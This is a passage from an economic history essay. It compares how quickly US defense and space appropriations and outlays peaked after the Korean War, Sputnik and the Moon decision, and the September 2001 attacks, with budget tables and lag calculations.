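The result for FY1951 can't be right, because American troops fought in Korea throughout that fiscal year. The method assumes that rearmament would have grown by the same amount each year, but early spending probably went disproportionately to the war. The war's share was therefore probably higher than 45 percent, though we can't tell from this method how much higher. The distinction between war spending and rearmament is also somewhat artificial, since the same aircraft or division could serve in Korea and later in Europe.

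### What made the speed possible

NSC-68 gave officials a case for rearmament before they needed one, and Truman adopted its conclusions on 29 September 1950. That probably saved months of argument over the later budgets, but it mattered less for the July and August requests, which followed from the immediate needs of the war. Officials still had to work out the budgets in detail. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the Navy, complained that they had revised the April supplemental at least four times and never had more than three weeks to prepare a complete budget.

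The Second World War had also left the country with experienced people and stored equipment. Marshall had led the Army throughout the war, and Lovett had been the War Department's senior civilian official for air forces. By 1 September 1950 the administration had decided to call up 258,000 reservists, many of them veterans. The Navy still had warships in storage.

Factories from the Second World War seem to have helped less. Jets had made the Air Force's aircraft from that war obsolete, and Marshall told Congress that the most important task was to develop production facilities, including assembly lines and tools. The country could enlarge its forces much faster than it could equip them with new weapons.

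Money did not limit the buildup at first. Congress raised taxes in 1950 and 1951, and the federal budget had a small surplus in FY1951, partly because little of the new defense money had been spent. By 1952 the government expected a deficit of about $14 billion for FY1953. Congress considered another tax increase politically unacceptable and cut the defense request instead.

Agreement about the threat was probably the most important factor. The Soviet atomic test pointed to a danger several years away, and officials disagreed about how much to spend in response. The invasion put American troops in combat within days, and many officials saw it as a sign that the Soviet Union might attack elsewhere. For FY1952 Congress gave the services slightly more than Truman had requested.

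Even at the height of the agreement, in the autumn of 1951, Congress provided only $75 million of the $535 million requested for civil defense and eliminated the shelter program. Truman called the amount "tragically insufficient" in a statement published by the Truman Library (1951).

### Spending after the war

Defense spending fell after the armistice but never returned to its prewar level. Outlays dropped to $35.2 billion in FY1955, about three times the FY1950 figure, then rose to $38.1 billion by FY1957. Adjusted for inflation, outlays in the decade after the war were lowest in FY1956, when they were still more than twice their FY1950 level.

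Officials had intended the increase to last. In December 1950 Lovett told Congress that the aim was a military establishment the country could sustain for years and expand quickly in an emergency. The Air Force kept most of what it had gained, with 137 wings in 1957 compared with 48 when the war began. The Army, however, shrank over the rest of the decade.

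## Sputnik, the Moon decision and the space budgets of 1957 to 1966

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October 1957. It was a harmless 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter, but many Americans believed that a rocket able to launch it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Spending on the American civilian space program did not peak until FY1966, when it reached 4.4 percent of the federal budget, and most of the increase followed another Soviet success in April 1961.

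### The first response

Leading Democrats blamed President Dwight Eisenhower's thrift. Senator Stuart Symington said the administration had slowed its missile program "for fiscal reasons". Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, chaired 20 hearings that winter, and his subcommittee urged more spending on missiles and space. The physicist Edward Teller called the launch a defeat "worse than Pearl Harbor", as Wang (2015) recounts in *Sputnik Moments*.

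Public alarm over Sputnik may have been limited. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic and that politicians and journalists produced much of the crisis, as cited in *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a Cornell University Press chapter on Eisenhower's response. Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". A Pentagon official had just told him that an Army rocket could have put an American satellite into orbit at least a year earlier.

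Eisenhower accepted more defense spending than he thought necessary, but he held it well below what his critics wanted. In January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion in supplemental money for missiles, bombers and warning systems, a little over 3 percent of what the Pentagon spent in FY1957. He also appointed a White House science adviser and set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in the Pentagon, partly to stop the services from competing over new technology. Congress roughly tripled the National Science Foundation's yearly appropriation, to about $135 million. In September 1958 it passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorized about $1 billion over several years for student loans, science teaching and similar purposes.

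The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) began work on 1 October 1958, almost a year after Sputnik. It took over an aircraft research agency with about 8,000 employees and a budget of about $100 million. The *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) puts NASA's FY1959 funding at $330.9 million, but most of this was not new money. Congress had voted $101.1 million for the older agency, and another $146.6 million came from space projects that the Pentagon handed over, including $59.2 million from ARPA. Congress voted only $83.2 million for NASA itself.

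Congress gave NASA $95.8 million less than the administration requested for that first year, but made up $38.5 million of the difference in FY1960. American military and civilian space programs together received $785 million in budget authority for FY1959, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. That was about 2 percent of the Pentagon's yearly spending at the time.

### NASA's budget from FY1959 to FY1967

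The requests, appropriations, obligations and outlays below come from Van Nimmen and colleagues. The shares of federal outlays come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. Those tables start in FY1962, so the FY1961 share comes from *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a study of the space program's economic effects.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Obligations | Outlays | Share of federal outlays |
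|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 427 | 331 | 299 | 146 | – |
| 1960 | 508 | 524 | 487 | 401 | – |
| 1961 | 965 | 964 | 908 | 744 | 0.9% |
| 1962 | 1,940 | 1,825 | 1,692 | 1,257 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 3,787 | 3,674 | 3,448 | 2,552 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 5,712 | 5,100 | 4,865 | 4,171 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5,445 | 5,250 | 5,501 | 5,093 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5,260 | 5,175 | 5,351 | 5,933 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5,012 | 4,968 | 5,012 | 5,426 | 3.4% |

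(NASA only, in millions of current dollars.)

Appropriations and obligations peaked in FY1965 and outlays in FY1966. The peak in outlays is clear, because they were 16 percent higher in FY1966 than the year before and 9 percent higher than the year after. The FY1965 appropriations law, however, included $72.5 million that Congress gave in response to a supplemental request for the FY1964 program. If that money is counted in FY1964, appropriations were $5,172 million for FY1964, $5,178 million for FY1965 and $5,175 million for FY1966. Congress had therefore raised funding to its highest level by FY1964 and kept it roughly level for three years.

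NASA paid out its money faster than the Pentagon had during the Korean War. By June 1964, NASA had paid out 75 percent of what Congress had appropriated since FY1959. By June 1953, the Pentagon had paid out less than half of what Congress had voted for weapons, research and construction. Much of NASA's money went to engineering work, which contractors could bill for as they did it. NASA spent its construction money more slowly. Construction appropriations peaked at $776 million in FY1963, but construction outlays did not peak until FY1966, at $572 million.

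The Congressional Research Service report comparing the Manhattan Project with the Apollo Moon-landing program gives a lower figure for the peak. It puts NASA's total funding in FY1966 at $4.5 billion, compared with the $5.2 billion that Congress appropriated and the $5.9 billion that NASA paid out.

The $4.5 billion probably covers only research and development, the largest of NASA's three accounts, and leaves out construction and running costs. The U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 1966* (1965) capped research and development at $4.54 billion, including $2,967,385,000 for Apollo. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, an online copy of a NASA history, gives the same Apollo figure beside a "NASA total" of $4.51 billion. Its totals cover the whole agency up to FY1963, but from FY1964 on they are close to the research and development account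 alone. The Congressional Research Service took its Apollo data from a later NASA compilation, which may have repeated these totals. The error doesn't affect the Service's estimate that Apollo alone accounted for 2.2 percent of federal outlays in the peak year.

### The decision of 1961

In his last budget, submitted in January 1961, Eisenhower requested $1.11 billion for NASA for FY1962, 15 percent more than it had for FY1961. NASA was already working on Mercury, its first program to put a person in space, but had little assurance of money for human spaceflight after Mercury.

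President John Kennedy, who took office that month, did not change this at first. On 17 March NASA asked for $1.42 billion, including $72.1 million for early work on Apollo. The Bureau of the Budget approved $1.24 billion and kept Apollo at the $29.5 million in Eisenhower's budget, according to Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5*.

On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. He also requested an additional $549 million for NASA's FY1962 budget, three times the amount the Bureau of the Budget had refused in March.

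Congress authorized the whole $1.78 billion request in July and appropriated $1.67 billion of it on 17 August, twelve weeks after Kennedy's speech. A later supplemental appropriation raised the FY1962 total to $1.83 billion, almost twice the FY1961 figure, and Congress doubled that total for FY1963.

### The lag from Sputnik and from 1961

A single law, signed on 30 August 1964, provided all of NASA's $5.25 billion for FY1965, so the appropriations lag ends on that date. The table also gives the lag to the end of the fiscal year, as it does for Korea.

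| End of the count | From Sputnik | From Gagarin's flight | From Kennedy's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest appropriation signed (30 August 1964) | 83 months | 41 months | 39 months |
| End of peak year for appropriations (30 June 1965) | 93 months | 51 months | 49 months |
| End of peak year for outlays (30 June 1966) | 105 months | 63 months | 61 months |

Sputnik is a reasonable starting point for the count because the Moon program depended on what the government had built since 1957. By 1961 NASA had laboratories, a launch program, and the Army's rocket engineers and their Saturn rocket. It had also chosen to buy most of its work from private companies. Without that preparation, no agency could have used the Moon program's money so soon. Gagarin's flight also had more effect because many Americans already believed they were losing a space race.

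The case for counting from 1961 is that nobody had planned a program of that size before then. Appropriations for FY1961, three years after Sputnik, were only 18 percent of the later peak. If NASA's budget had kept growing by 15 percent a year, as in Eisenhower's last request, it would have reached the $5.25 billion peak in about FY1973. This crude extrapolation suggests how much of the peak depended on Kennedy's decision.

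The 83 months from Sputnik include the time it took to persuade a president that the rivalry in space deserved a very large budget. The 39 months from Kennedy's request mostly measure how fast the government could build up a program once he had chosen its goal. The government was slow to reach the peak appropriation after Sputnik but moved quickly after Kennedy's request. By December 1963, 31 months after the request, Congress had already reached 97 percent of the peak.

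Sputnik alone did not produce the spending of the 1960s, which politicians and commentators often have in mind when they announce a new "Sputnik moment". President Barack Obama announced one in 2011, and others did so after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model in January 2025.

Even 39 months is much longer than the 16 months from the invasion of South Korea to the largest defense appropriation of that war, partly because the Pentagon could spend at once on soldiers and on equipment that manufacturers already knew how to make, while NASA first had to design its spacecraft and rockets. According to *Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office by Moore and Webre (1991), a large research project begins with engineering and construction, and its need for money rises quickly over several years as the work expands. NASA paid out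 $1.26 billion in FY1962, so most of a $5 billion appropriation that year would have gone unspent.

NASA also needed time to find people. Its own staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, while contractor staff on its projects grew from 30,500 to 376,700. Using contractors let the program add people much faster than a government agency could have hired them.

### Prestige and military need

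Wang argues that Sputnik made national prestige a new reason for the federal government to pay for science. Before 1957, the main argument had been security. Afterwards, scientists could also argue that an expensive project with no obvious practical use would improve the country's standing abroad. Eisenhower's advisers used this argument to win support for a $100 million particle accelerator at Stanford.

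Eisenhower was skeptical of spending on space for prestige. He resisted early proposals to send probes to the Moon because the United States had no enemy there. The Moon landing that Kennedy chose also had little direct military use.

The budgets support the view that prestige drove most of the increase after 1961. The Pentagon received 62 percent of the government's space budget in FY1959 but only 23 percent in FY1965. Between FY1961 and FY1966, the annual total for all agencies grew by about $5.2 billion. NASA's space programs accounted for 80 percent of that increase and the Pentagon's for 17 percent. If military need had been the main reason, more of the money would probably have gone to military satellites and launchers.

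Security and prestige are harder to separate in the first response, to Sputnik. Johnson told his colleagues in January 1958 that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth", and many people saw Sputnik mainly as evidence about missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this view by presenting the satellite as proof that his country had an intercontinental missile. Prestige also mattered for security, since a country that looked technically weak might lose allies or invite threats. But a president has more freedom in deciding how much to spend on prestige than on defense against an invasion, which helps explain why Eisenhower and Kennedy reacted so differently to similar Soviet successes.

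### What the contracts did for local industry

Advocates of public research often cite the Moon program as an investment that paid for itself through new technology. Kantor and Whalley tested part of this claim by measuring how NASA's contracts affected American manufacturing.

NASA may have chosen places that were going to grow anyway, so simply comparing places with and without its contracts would be misleading. Kantor and Whalley therefore looked for industries that were well suited to space work before the space race began. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program to list the technologies a space program needs, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialized in them. They compared the growth of these local industries with that of others, before and after the space race, using data on large urban counties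 from 1947 to 1992.

The industries that already had space skills before the space race received more NASA money, and their output, employment and capital grew more. They had not been growing noticeably faster than the others before then, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the difference. In the 2023 version of the study, each dollar of NASA contracts raised local manufacturing output, measured as value added, by about $1.60. Other studies have found similar effects for ordinary government spending.

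The study found no sign that NASA's contracts made neighboring firms more productive, as they would have if new technology had spread to those firms. It could have missed some benefits, because it left out universities, NASA's own laboratories, industries other than manufacturing and the spread of technology abroad. The version that Kantor and Whalley (2025) published in the *American Economic Review* is more cautious than the first and calls the economic effects "only modest". In a summary by Florida State University (2026), Kantor described the geopolitical benefits as real but the economic ones as "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume".

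The method also helps explain how NASA could spend so quickly after 1961, when its budget grew more than fivefold in four years. NASA needed results soon, so it bought from companies that already had relevant skills, many of which they had developed before Sputnik.

### Why funding fell before the first landing

NASA's spending had been falling for three years when astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. Outlays in FY1969 were $4.25 billion, 28 percent below the peak, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Historical Tables*.

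Most of the early decline came from work that NASA had finished or nearly finished. Its yearly obligations fell by $830 million between FY1966 and FY1968, and three items accounted for 97 percent of that. Apollo fell by $436 million as it moved from building equipment to flying it, construction by $206 million, and Gemini, the program of two-person flights that ended in 1966, by $163 million.

NASA wanted to start new projects as old ones finished, so its total budget did not have to fall. It sought $5.58 billion for FY1967, which would have been a record. President Johnson cut the request to $5.01 billion, and Congress appropriated $4.97 billion. If NASA had received the full amount, the peak appropriation would have come in September 1966 at the earliest, 107 months after Sputnik instead of 83. The peak therefore came when it did partly because political support weakened.

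By 1966 many Americans thought their country had already won the space race, and Johnson's social programs and the war in Vietnam were competing with the space program for money, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. Congress had shown signs of weaker support as early as 1963, when it cut NASA's FY1964 request by $612 million, or 11 percent, its largest cut of the decade in dollars. James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961, had expected support to weaken. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes how he tried, without much success, to get a lasting commitment from Congress and the president before the sense of crisis faded.

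Webb also made NASA's early estimate for Apollo, about $20 billion, as high as he could so that the program could survive later cuts. The estimate was close to Apollo's direct costs, which came to $20.6 billion, or $25.8 billion with facilities, salaries and overhead, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had cost about fifteen times its first estimate.

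The cuts fell mainly on programs that had no deadline. In 1967, when Johnson warned that the federal deficit might reach $29 billion, Congress cut NASA's FY1968 request by about a tenth. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, it reduced Apollo by only 2 percent, but cut space science by 22 percent and Apollo Applications, the planned successor to the Moon program, by 31 percent. It also refused to fund Voyager, a planned program of planetary probes. Kennedy's goal protected Apollo until the program was close to success, but gave Congress no reason to keep NASA's budget at its peak afterwards.

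## The September 2001 attacks and the security budgets of 2001 to 2011

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists crashed hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon in Virginia, and a fourth hijacked airliner crashed in Pennsylvania. Congress passed a $40 billion emergency appropriation three days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 18 September. Defense budgets then kept growing for most of the decade, partly because of later decisions such as the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

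### The emergency law

Congress could act within a week because it postponed most of the decisions about how to use the money. The *2001 Emergency Supplemental Appropriations Act* named five broad purposes, from disaster recovery to national security, and let the president transfer money to any authorized federal activity that served them. At least half the money had to go to recovery in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania.

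Congress kept some control over the timing. The president could release the first $10 billion after consulting the leaders of the appropriations committees. Before an agency could receive any of the next $10 billion, the White House budget office had to send Congress a spending plan and wait 15 days. The last $20 billion required another act of Congress.

Bush released $5.1 billion on 21 September, according to a White House letter (2001). The total reached $6.9 billion by the end of the month, and the White House added $195.9 million on 5 October. By then, agencies had access to about 18 percent of the $40 billion.

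In the White House's *House Document 107-135* (2001), dated 17 October, Bush asked Congress to provide the remaining $20 billion. Members disagreed about whether $40 billion was enough, whether homeland security was getting its share and whether New York would receive the half that many had expected. Bush threatened to veto any spending above $40 billion that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Terrorism*. On 10 January 2002 he signed the yearly defense appropriation, which allocated the remaining $20 billion. Congress had agreed on the $40 billion total in three days, but took almost four months to finish allocating it.

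The Department of Defense records $22.9 billion of budget authority from the emergency law in FY2001. That is more than the $20 billion that agencies could use without another act, so the department probably attributes some later money to the original law.

### Defense budgets from FY2001 to FY2012

The budget authority figures below come from the Department of Defense's Green Book for FY2014 and cover only that department. The figures for outlays come from the Office of Management and Budget's historical tables, and those for shares of GDP come from the FY2025 Green Book. Both cover all of national defense.

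| Fiscal year | Regular budget | War funding | Total budget authority | Outlays | Outlays as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 287.4 | 22.9 | 316.2 | 304.7 | 2.9% |
| 2002 | 328.2 | 16.9 | 345.1 | 348.5 | 3.2% |
| 2003 | 364.9 | 72.5 | 437.5 | 404.7 | 3.6% |
| 2004 | 376.5 | 90.8 | 467.6 | 455.8 | 3.8% |
| 2005 | 400.1 | 75.6 | 478.9 | 495.3 | 3.9% |
| 2006 | 410.6 | 115.8 | 534.5 | 521.8 | 3.8% |
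| 2007 | 431.5 | 166.3 | 600.9 | 551.3 | 3.9% |
| 2008 | 479.0 | 186.9 | 665.9 | 616.1 | 4.2% |
| 2009 | 513.2 | 145.7 | 666.3 | 661.0 | 4.6% |
| 2010 | 527.9 | 162.4 | 691.0 | 693.5 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 528.2 | 158.8 | 687.0 | 705.6 | 4.6% |
| 2012 | 530.4 | 115.1 | 645.5 | 677.9 | 4.2% |

(Billions of current dollars. Totals for some years include other supplementals, such as hurricane relief.)

The fall in war funding in FY2005 results from bookkeeping. Late in FY2004 Congress voted $25 billion for the following year's war costs, but the accounts record it under FY2004. Moving it to FY2005 gives $65.8 billion for FY2004 and $100.6 billion for FY2005, so war funding dipped in FY2004 and then rose every year until FY2008.

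Total budget authority peaked in FY2010 in current dollars but in FY2008 in constant dollars, because it rose less than 4 percent between those years, more slowly than the Pentagon's prices. Outlays peaked in FY2011 in current dollars. They grew by only 1.7 percent that year, about as fast as prices, so FY2010 and FY2011 were almost level in constant dollars. The share of GDP peaked in FY2010, partly because of the recession of 2008 and 2009.

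Congress provided the war money through three laws in FY2008 and three in FY2010. No single law provided the decisive sum, so the appropriations lags run to the end of the fiscal year. The last two columns count from later triggers: the invasion of Iraq on 20 March 2003 and Bush's announcement on 10 January 2007 that he would send more troops there.

| End of the count | From the attacks | From the invasion of Iraq | From the 2007 troop increase |
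|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency law signed (18 September 2001) | 7 days | – | – |
| Peak budget authority, constant dollars (30 September 2008) | 84 months | 66 months | 20 months |
| Peak budget authority, current dollars (30 September 2010) | 108 months | 90 months | 44 months |
| Peak outlays, current dollars (30 September 2011) | 120 months | 102 months | 56 months |

### How much the wars added

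*The Cost of Iraq, Afghanistan, and Other Global War on Terror Operations* (Belasco, 2014) divides the Pentagon's war funding by operation. The figures for Afghanistan include smaller operations against terrorists elsewhere. The "enhanced security" category covers air patrols over the United States, guards for military bases and repairs to the Pentagon.

| Fiscal year | Afghanistan | Iraq | Enhanced security |
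|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 22.0 | 0 | 13.0 |
| 2003 | 16.7 | 48.0 | 6.0 |
| 2004 | 13.2 | 57.1 | 4.0 |
| 2005 | 17.9 | 77.1 | 2.0 |
| 2006 | 17.5 | 91.9 | 1.0 |
| 2007 | 29.2 | 127.1 | 0.5 |
| 2008 | 36.1 | 140.3 | 0.2 |
| 2009 | 52.6 | 89.6 | 0.2 |
| 2010 | 88.2 | 59.9 | 0.1 |
| 2011 | 103.1 | 42.7 | 0.1 |
| 2012 | 96.3 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

(Department of Defense only, in billions of current dollars.)

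The operations tied most directly to the attacks, those in Afghanistan and at home, received a combined $35.0 billion in FY2001 and FY2002, nearly all of it for the first year after the attacks. Their funding then fell to $22.7 billion in FY2003 and $17.2 billion in FY2004. Without Iraq, war funding would therefore have peaked by September 2002 and stayed below that peak at least until the fighting in Afghanistan worsened later in the decade.

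Iraq soon cost much more than either. Six months after the invasion, about 149,000 American troops were in the country. By December the number had fallen to 124,000. It stayed near that level for three years, but yearly funding kept rising. After Bush ordered the 2007 increase, troop numbers peaked at 165,000 that November and funding peaked in FY2008.

The total for FY2008 was $378.5 billion higher than the regular budget for FY2001. Growth in the regular budget accounts for 51 percent of that increase, Iraq for 37 percent and Afghanistan for about 10 percent.

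Official projections from 2004 also suggest that war funding produced the peak. That July, the Congressional Research Service reported projections of $466.8 billion in Pentagon budget authority for FY2008, excluding any future war supplementals. The regular budget for that year turned out to be $479.0 billion, less than 3 percent higher, so the government had planned most of the regular budget's growth by 2004. Total budget authority, including war funding, exceeded the projection by $199.1 billion, and war funding made up 94 percent of the difference.

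The war in Iraq does not explain why current-dollar budget authority peaked as late as FY2010. By that year funding for Iraq had fallen by more than half from its peak, while funding for Afghanistan had more than doubled since FY2008. Bush had begun sending more troops to Afghanistan, and President Barack Obama added to the increase after taking office in 2009. The number of American troops there grew from about 20,000 in 2005 to 100,000 in May 2011.

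Subtracting the money for Iraq from total budget authority moves the current-dollar peak a year later:

FY2008: 665.9 − 140.3 = $525.6 billion

FY2010: 691.0 − 59.9 = $631.1 billion

FY2011: 687.0 − 42.7 = $644.3 billion

FY2012: 645.5 − 13.5 = $632.0 billion

This calculation assumes that the rest of the budget would have been the same without the Iraq war, which is doubtful. Some of the troops who went to Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010 might have gone earlier if they had not been needed in Iraq. Still, the calculation suggests that Iraq made the budget much larger in the middle of the decade but did not delay its peak. The peak came later because of Afghanistan and the regular budget.

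### What counted as war spending

Troop numbers explain only part of the rise to FY2008. In July 2006 the Pentagon told the services to request war money only for the extra costs of current operations. On 25 October, eleven weeks before Bush announced the troop increase, Deputy Defense Secretary Gordon England told them to request money for the "longer war on terror" as well. According to Belasco, he gave them two weeks to submit new requests and did not define the phrase.

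The services then asked for more upgrades to tanks, trucks and other equipment. War funding for procurement (buying weapons and equipment) rose from $22.9 billion in FY2006 to $49.5 billion in FY2007 and $65.9 billion in FY2008. This rise accounted for 60 percent of the increase in war funding over those two years.

Some of this equipment met urgent needs in Iraq, but much of it did not. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2007 that more than 40 percent of the Army's money for repairing and replacing war-worn equipment was going to other purposes, such as buying better models and filling old shortages. At the start of FY2008, the Pentagon had not yet put on contract $45 billion of its war money for equipment and similar investments. Belasco suggests that the services may have requested money early because they expected it to be harder to get once troops came home.

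Budget rules encouraged this, because emergency money was exempt from annual spending limits. By law, an emergency had to be sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary, but in practice it was enough for Congress and the president to agree. Congress also used the exemption when it put $10 billion for a reorganization of Army brigades into the war budgets of FY2005 and FY2006, which left more room in the Army's regular budget.

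In 2009 the Obama administration restored tighter rules, and war procurement fell to $34.6 billion. The FY2008 peak in constant dollars therefore reflects both the fighting in Iraq and a temporary change in what the Pentagon counted as a war cost. The October 2006 memo acted as a later trigger, although most accounts of the period would not list it as one.

### Armored vehicles, biodefense and intelligence

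Funding for some narrower programs peaked much sooner after the event or decision that started them. The clearest case is enhanced security, whose costs were highest in the first year, mainly because many were one-time expenses, such as the $1.3 billion for rebuilding the Pentagon. The lag was at most 12 months, to the end of FY2002.

The table below shows three other surges. The second column is war procurement outside the Army, Navy and Air Force accounts. In FY2008 it was mostly for mine-resistant ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles, heavy trucks whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts from roadside bombs. Project BioShield is a fund for buying medicines and vaccines against biological and similar attacks. The intelligence figures are totals published by the Director of National Intelligence.

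| Fiscal year | War procurement outside the services | Project BioShield | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Not published |
| 2005 | 0.6 | 2.5 | Not published |
| 2006 | 1.5 | 0 | Not published |
| 2007 | 2.7 | 0 | 63.5 |
| 2008 | 18.2 | 0 | 70.4 |
| 2009 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 76.2 |
| 2010 | 3.1 | 0 | 80.1 |
| 2011 | 2.9 | 0 | 78.6 |
| 2012 | 4.0 | 0 | 75.4 |

(Billions of current dollars. BioShield amounts are shown in the year when they became available.)

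In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAP vehicles the Pentagon's highest priority for new equipment. Congress put $16.8 billion into a special account for them in FY2008, according to Belasco, and that fiscal year ended 16 months after Gates's decision. The Pentagon could spend the money quickly because companies already made vehicles of this kind. The regular procurement budget for the same group of agencies was −$11.6 billion in FY2008, probably because the Pentagon transferred much of the MRAP money to the services that bought the vehicles.

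Counting from Gates's decision leaves out the years when roadside bombs were already killing soldiers in Iraq. The lag from the invasion was 66 months, which includes the time it took a senior official to choose the product. The shorter figure measures only how fast the government could buy a known product after that choice.

The MRAP surge and the total defense budget, measured in constant dollars, both peaked in FY2008, and the vehicles helped produce the budget's peak. Without the special account, total budget authority would have grown by at least 6 percent between FY2008 and FY2010, probably faster than prices, which would have moved the constant-dollar peak to FY2010.

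A separate shock for biodefense came from letters containing anthrax, the first postmarked 18 September 2001, which killed five people that autumn. The Congressional Research Service counted $1.6 billion for combating bioterrorism in the emergency funding, about 4 percent of the total. The homeland security appropriation that Bush signed on 1 October 2003 provided a larger sum, $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield. Because one law provided the whole $5.6 billion, the appropriations lag was 24 months from the first letters.

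The law released the money in stages, the largest in FY2005. The money was hard to spend because the products the government wanted often did not exist yet. In November 2004 the government awarded VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, an $877 million contract for a new anthrax vaccine, and canceled it in December 2006 after the company missed a deadline. The government had decided what to buy, as it had with the MRAP vehicles, but no manufacturer was ready to deliver it.

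Intelligence spending peaked much later, in FY2010, 108 months after the attacks, at three times the $26.7 billion of FY1998. The government published no complete totals for FY1999 through FY2006, so we can't tell how much of the growth came immediately after the attacks. The part that supports military operations also peaked in FY2010, while the national program, which includes the Central Intelligence Agency, peaked a year later at $54.6 billion.

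BioShield and enhanced security show that a program with a defined purpose can get its largest appropriation years before the total peaks. Intelligence had no single product to finish and served two wars as well as the search for terrorists. Its budget peaked at about the same time as the defense total.

### An immediate response or a slow climb

The government may have responded at once and then kept finding new reasons to spend, in which case security spending should have jumped after identifiable decisions and leveled off or fallen between them. Alternatively, a threat without a clear location or end date may have led to a long, gradual increase, in which case spending should have grown fairly steadily even without such decisions.

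War funding fits the first reading better. Money for Afghanistan and enhanced security rose sharply after the attacks and then fell until FY2004. The later increases followed the invasion of Iraq, the 2006 memo and the decisions to send more troops to Iraq and Afghanistan.

The regular budget rose every year from FY2001 to FY2010, by 84 percent in all, which seems to support the second reading. But about two-thirds of that increase came in FY2002, FY2003, FY2008 and FY2009. The increases in FY2002 and FY2003 followed the attacks, while those in FY2008 and FY2009 followed a January 2007 decision to enlarge the Army and the Marine Corps by 92,000 people. According to Belasco, the Pentagon included $12.1 billion for this expansion in its regular FY2008 request. That is about a quarter of the regular budget's growth that year.

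Some of the growth would have happened without the attacks. The Congressional Research Service found that defense budget authority had already risen by 8.6 percent after inflation from FY1999 through FY2001, and pay and prices rose throughout the decade. The regular budget grew little after FY2010, and the Budget Control Act of 2011 then limited it.

The second reading still helps explain why the government kept making new decisions. A campaign against terrorism had no obvious end point, and the phrase "longer war on terror" could cover almost any military purchase. The Bush administration also presented the invasion of Iraq as part of that campaign, so the later triggers were not fully separate from the first shock. Nobody can know, however, whether the United States would have invaded without the attacks.

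The lags of 84 to 120 months therefore mostly measure how long new decisions kept adding to the budget, and are a poor guide to how fast the government could act. The seven days to the emergency law overstate that speed, because most of the money was not yet available. The best measure of the first response is probably the 12 months to the end of FY2002. By then Congress had allocated the whole $40 billion, and the first wave of war funding had peaked.

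## What made some surges peak within two years and others after seven

Appropriations peaked within two years of Pearl Harbor and the invasion of South Korea, but took about seven years or longer to peak after Sputnik and the attacks of September 2001.

| Shock | First emergency money | Peak appropriations | Peak outlays | Rise in spending (percentage points of GDP) | Lags from another starting point |
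|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Signed after 10 days | June 1942, 7 months | June 1945, 43 months | 36 | Fall of France, June 1940: 24 and 60 months |
| Invasion of South Korea, 25 June 1950 | Signed after 3 months | October 1951, 16 months | June 1953, 36 months | 9 | Chinese attack, November 1950: 11 and 31 months |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Requested after 3 months | August 1964, 83 months | June 1966, 105 months | 0.8 | Kennedy's request, May 1961: 39 and 61 months |
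| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Signed after 7 days | September 2010, 108 months (84 in constant dollars) | September 2011, 120 months | 1.8 | Troop increase in Iraq, January 2007: 44 months (20 in constant dollars) and 56 months |

(The last column gives the lag to peak appropriations and then to peak outlays. The Sputnik row covers NASA, except that the emergency money was for defense.)

For the three military cases, the rise in the table runs from the last fiscal year before the surge to the year with the highest share of GDP, using figures from the Department of Defense. The same source implies that all federal outlays came to about 17.8 percent of GDP in FY1966. NASA received 4.4 percent of those outlays, which gives its share of the economy:

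0.044 × 17.8% = 0.8% of GDP

In the slow cases, outlays peaked late mainly because appropriations did. The time needed to build things explains little of the difference between the fast and slow cases. Outlays peaked one fiscal year after appropriations in Korea, in the space program and (in current dollars) after 2001. The gap was much longer only in the Second World War, at three years, because by mid-1942 Congress had funded far more than industry could soon deliver.

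### How Ramey and Shapiro dated military shocks

Four cases are too few for an average to mean much. Economists who study how government spending affects the economy have a similar problem, and they need to know when people first learned that spending would rise, which can be long before the government spends the money. In 1998 Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro identified these dates by looking for when Business Week suddenly began to forecast a large rise in defense spending because of a political event unrelated to the state of the American economy, as Ramey explains in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks* (2011).

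Ramey and Shapiro identified three events that led to forecasts of higher defense spending. The first was the invasion of South Korea. Within a week Business Week predicted more money for defense, and by August it expected defense spending to more than triple by fiscal 1952. Vietnam was harder to date. The magazine was still discussing defense cuts in July 1964, and the Gulf of Tonkin incident that August brought no forecasts of higher spending. Ramey and Shapiro therefore chose the February 1965 attack on an American barracks, after which President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam. The third event was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Ramey later added September 2001.

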